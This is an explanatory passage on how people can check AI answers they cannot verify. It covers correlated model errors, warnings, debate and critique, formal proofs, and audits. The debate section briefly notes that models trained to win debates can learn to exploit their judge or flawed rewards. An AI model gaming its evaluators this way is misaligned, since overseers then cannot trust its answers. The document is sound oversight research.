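In the second row, agreement still lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 3.8%. But a user who assumes independence will expect only a third as many errors among the agreed answers as there are.

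Choosing models from different developers may do little to reduce the errors they share. Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict from each model's internal activity whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, errors were less correlated in pairs from different model families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 instead of 0.36), but the share of false claims that both accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% instead of 9.8%). With another type, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9% instead of 8.4%). Shared errors also depend on each model's accuracy, so replacing a good second model with a more different but less accurate one can increase them.

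More models add little if their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, mainly by whether the second followed from the first. The number of independent votes to which *k* correlated votes are equivalent is roughly

*k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ],

where ρ is now the average correlation between pairs of judges. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. However many similar judges one added, the total would stay below 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%.

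All nine judges chose the same label for 319 pairs, and about 29 of these labels were wrong. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. But some of these mistakes may be matters of opinion, because the reference label was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. On questions that models got wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but without an answer key nobody could tell which one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more errors, so improving accuracy does not remove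 this problem.

Even when the errors of every pair of models have a low correlation, all the models can be wrong on the same question. Suppose each of three models gets two of four questions wrong. If all three miss the first question and each misses a different one of the other three, the errors of any two models are uncorrelated, yet no model gets the first question right.

| | Model A is wrong on | Model B is wrong on | Model C is wrong on | All three are wrong on |
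|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | Question 1 |
| Second group | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | No question |

In both groups, any two models share exactly one error and the correlation between their errors is zero, but in the first group no method of choosing among the models' answers can get question 1 right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved the general point and measured how often models fail together. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models tested were wrong on the same 17 (5.2%), more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs predicted. Errors in the answer key could account for some of the 17, since they would make every good model look wrong.

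One type of error shared by two models can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims is false. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs and, in 6 of those, both also accept the true one. The check then shows that they share an error on at least 6% of the pairs. It misses the other four because at least one model accepts only the false claim. In the experiments, the check detected between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, even when they are wrong.

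A second model can also help without giving its own answer. Tan and colleagues fed one model's answers into another and trained a classifier on the second model's internal activity. Combining this classifier with one trained on the first model raised the AUC from 0.73 to 0.83 for one Llama model's repeated errors on science questions, even though the training questions came from a different dataset. Training the classifiers still requires questions with known answers.

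### Warnings and prompts to think first

A system can show its users signs of doubt, which they then have to act on. In the experiment by Ventura and colleagues, 418 lay people saw a reliability score next to each verdict on a skin lesion, based on how closely the image resembled the model's training data. How well people's judgements of individual cases matched the model's performance depended instead on an introduction that explained the model's limitations, including that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could change the verdict. Their judgements did not become better calibrated over 15 cases.

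*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more direct warning. In this randomised trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating. The light and the rating were based on the average rating of three models from different families.

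Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers all six cases, so some of the gain may have come from green lights that led physicians to accept sound advice. If the whole gain came from the three faulty cases, it would be about 15 points per faulty case. The overall score also cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

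The traffic light is another agreement check, so correlated errors limit it too. The researchers inserted the mistakes themselves, so the three rating models were not especially likely to share them. If ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, other models are more likely to make it too, and the light may be green. The trial is good evidence that physicians can use a warning, but weaker evidence that the warning would appear when they need it.

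*Cognitive forcing* instead adds a step that makes people think before they accept an answer, such as writing down their own answer first. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested this step with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group chose before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise, while another saw the recommendation first. Half of the 12 recommendations matched the answers of an expert panel, and half contained a plausible error.

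When the advice was wrong, the odds of a right final answer were 1.9 times as high in the group that chose first. When the advice was right, that group's odds were 0.82 times as high. This second difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 1.13, so choosing first could still lower the odds of a right answer when the advice is right.

That possible loss matters because most advice from a good system is right. Suppose people who see the advice first reach the right answer 40% of the time when the advice is wrong and 80% when it is right. If they chose first instead, Yan's odds ratios imply that these figures would be about 56% and 77%. Choosing first would then improve overall accuracy only if more than about 17% of the advice was wrong. At lower error rates, it would still prevent some errors, but people would also reject more right answers.

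Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared other forcing steps in an experiment with 214 people, who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, and a third did both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

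People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and people who considered a failed step accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in over-reliance, so no forcing step clearly beat the "Proceed" button. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they rejected sound work. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but when they adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the odds of a correct judgement were less than half as high with that step as with none. The experiment therefore only weakly supports any of the steps. Participants found the question about a failed step more helpful, even though the group that considered it did worst on faulty work.

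### AI critiques and debate

A person who cannot judge an answer may still be able to judge an objection to it. If the designer's assistant writes that a clause is unenforceable, a second system might point out that the cited ruling concerned employees, not freelancers. She could check that by opening the ruling. In *debate*, a method proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides between them.

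*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on debate with human judges. People chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic, such as mirror life. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words. The share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

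Of the two methods, only debate improved on people's first answers. But the two groups' final accuracy differed by only 9 points, which is within the margin of error of roughly 15 points either way for groups of about 90 and 80 judges. The debate group also started below the 50% expected from guessing, which left more room for improvement, and it was still wrong 42% of the time afterwards.

Combining several people's verdicts helped further. When the researchers pooled judgements in small groups and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss their verdicts with each other did not improve accuracy further.

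Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve the verdict. When copies of the same model discussed a case, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. The study used programming problems and visual logic puzzles with an answer key. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of five pairings of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting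 more of the wrong solutions.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's objections. Neither condition held in the two pairings without a benefit, where the judges checked the solution much less often once a critic had commented on it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the conditions are plausible. A single critique produced nearly all of the improvement, so developers can leave out the later rounds of argument.

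Testing whether a critic is better than the judge requires cases with known answers. Developers can run that test on code, but the result may not carry over to contract law. Training models to win debates can also teach them to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which this happened and another in which debate training reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards. Developers can also reduce the need for critique by rewarding models for making their errors easier for people to spot.

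### Questions that a machine can check

Some questions can be put in a form that can be checked automatically. A programmer can write tests for a piece of code, and an analyst can recompute a statistic from the original data. The strictest version is in mathematics, where an author can write a statement and its proof in a proof language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. If the check succeeds, the statement is proved, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

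A proof checker would reject a step with the wrong sign, because the step would not follow from the one before. But it cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0 and Lean accepts a proof that 2 − 3 + 3 = 3. The proof is valid, but anyone who meant ordinary subtraction has proved a different statement from the one they intended. Similarly, a checker could accept a valid proof of a statement that itself contains a sign error.

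A person therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions, but can skip the proof. This is often much less work, since a statement may take a few lines and its proof hundreds of pages. Tests for ordinary programs give a weaker guarantee, because they cover only the inputs someone thought to try.

Most legal questions are hard to check this way. A program could confirm that a two-year state limit on such clauses would make the designer's five-year clause unenforceable. It could not establish that the state has such a limit, or that a court would consider the clause unreasonable. Splitting up the question still helps because it separates the parts she can check from the part she needs a lawyer for.

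### Outcome tracking and audits

If an answer comes late, an organisation can record each output and compare it with the outcome when it arrives. The record needs to include the version of the system and what the user did with the output. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a bad outcome came from following the advice or ignoring it.

Outcomes that become known without anyone checking can be unrepresentative. Of 1,000 people who ask about a contract clause, perhaps 20 end up in court, and their clauses are probably more contentious than the rest. A supplier can avoid this problem by picking answers at random and paying experts to check them. At $400 each, checking 300 answers would cost $120,000, which is far too much for the designer but only 12 cents per person for a service with a million users. The accuracy of the estimated error rate depends on the number of answers checked, not the number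 of users. When a decision prevents the outcome from being observed, the organisation may have to randomise some decisions, as the lender Monedo did.

In law, for example, users can get little of this information. Williams argues that lawyers need to know how often a tool fails at each task, how serious the failures are and how likely people are to catch them. Published studies cover only how often tools fail, and only for particular tools at one point in time. Besides the error rates of 17 to 33% for legal research tools, Williams cites rates of 58 to 82% for general-purpose models on questions about case law. These figures come from older systems, and the studies' methods differ too much for the figures to be compared. Nobody maintains a published set of error rates for separate tasks, such as summarising a ruling or finding a precedent, and the New York State Bar Association has acknowledged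 that independent benchmarks are not available.

The New York court system's documents call for error rates and lists of tasks for which lawyers should not use AI, and legal aid programmes are supposed to track their own errors. A small programme cannot learn much from its own checks. If it checks 50 answers and finds no errors, the error rate could still be almost 6%. If 20 programmes each checked 50 answers from the same tool to the same kind of question and found no errors, the upper limit would be 0.3%.

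Williams also warns that a judgement about one generated document does not carry over to the next, unlike a judgement about the results of searching a fixed set of files. This is a good reason not to treat one successful brief as evidence of reliability. The problem is smaller for narrow tasks, such as stating the holding of a ruling, because testers can ask many similar questions and count the errors.

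To find bias, auditors have to compare groups as well as count errors. One way is to send a system pairs of requests that differ only in a detail that should not matter. For example, an auditor could ask what a freelance designer should charge, changing only the designer's gender. The auditor doesn't need to know the right rate, because the two answers should be the same on average. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of $20, an auditor needs about 32 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of $10, and nearly 800 pairs for the same chance of detecting a gap of $2.

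Paired requests miss bias that enters through other information. In the health system that spent less on Black patients, changing the race on a patient's record might not have changed the predicted cost, because past spending already reflected the difference.

### Which missing answers each method can address

The table compares methods for the four ways an answer can be missing. It leaves out prompts to think first because they add no evidence about the answer.

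| Method | The user cannot check it | It comes late | A decision hides it | There is no agreed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted cases | Yes, if experts know the answers | Yes, with old cases | Only with randomised decisions | No |
| Agreement checks | Finds errors that vary | Finds unstable forecasts | Finds unstable forecasts | Shows disagreement, not error |
| Critique and debate | Yes, if the judge can test the objections | Finds faulty reasoning | Finds faulty reasoning | Sets out the arguments |
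| Proofs and tests | Yes, if someone can formalise the question | No | No | No |
| Outcome tracking | Only if an outcome arrives | Yes | Only with randomised decisions | No |
| Paired requests | Finds unequal treatment | Finds unequal treatment | Finds unequal treatment | Finds unequal treatment |

Paired requests work in every column because they do not need a right answer. However, they detect only unequal treatment, so a system that gives everyone the same bad advice would pass.

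The methods also differ in what someone with a single question can learn from them. Agreement checks, critiques and proofs examine the answer in front of the user. Planted cases, outcome tracking and audits measure how a system performs over many answers, so the designer cannot learn from them whether her particular answer is wrong, but she can use them to decide whether to pay for a check. Paying the lawyer $400 is worthwhile if the assistant is wrong about clauses like hers more than about 4.4% of the time. If the assistant answered about 70 planted questions on such clauses and got them all right, that would be enough to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is no higher than that.
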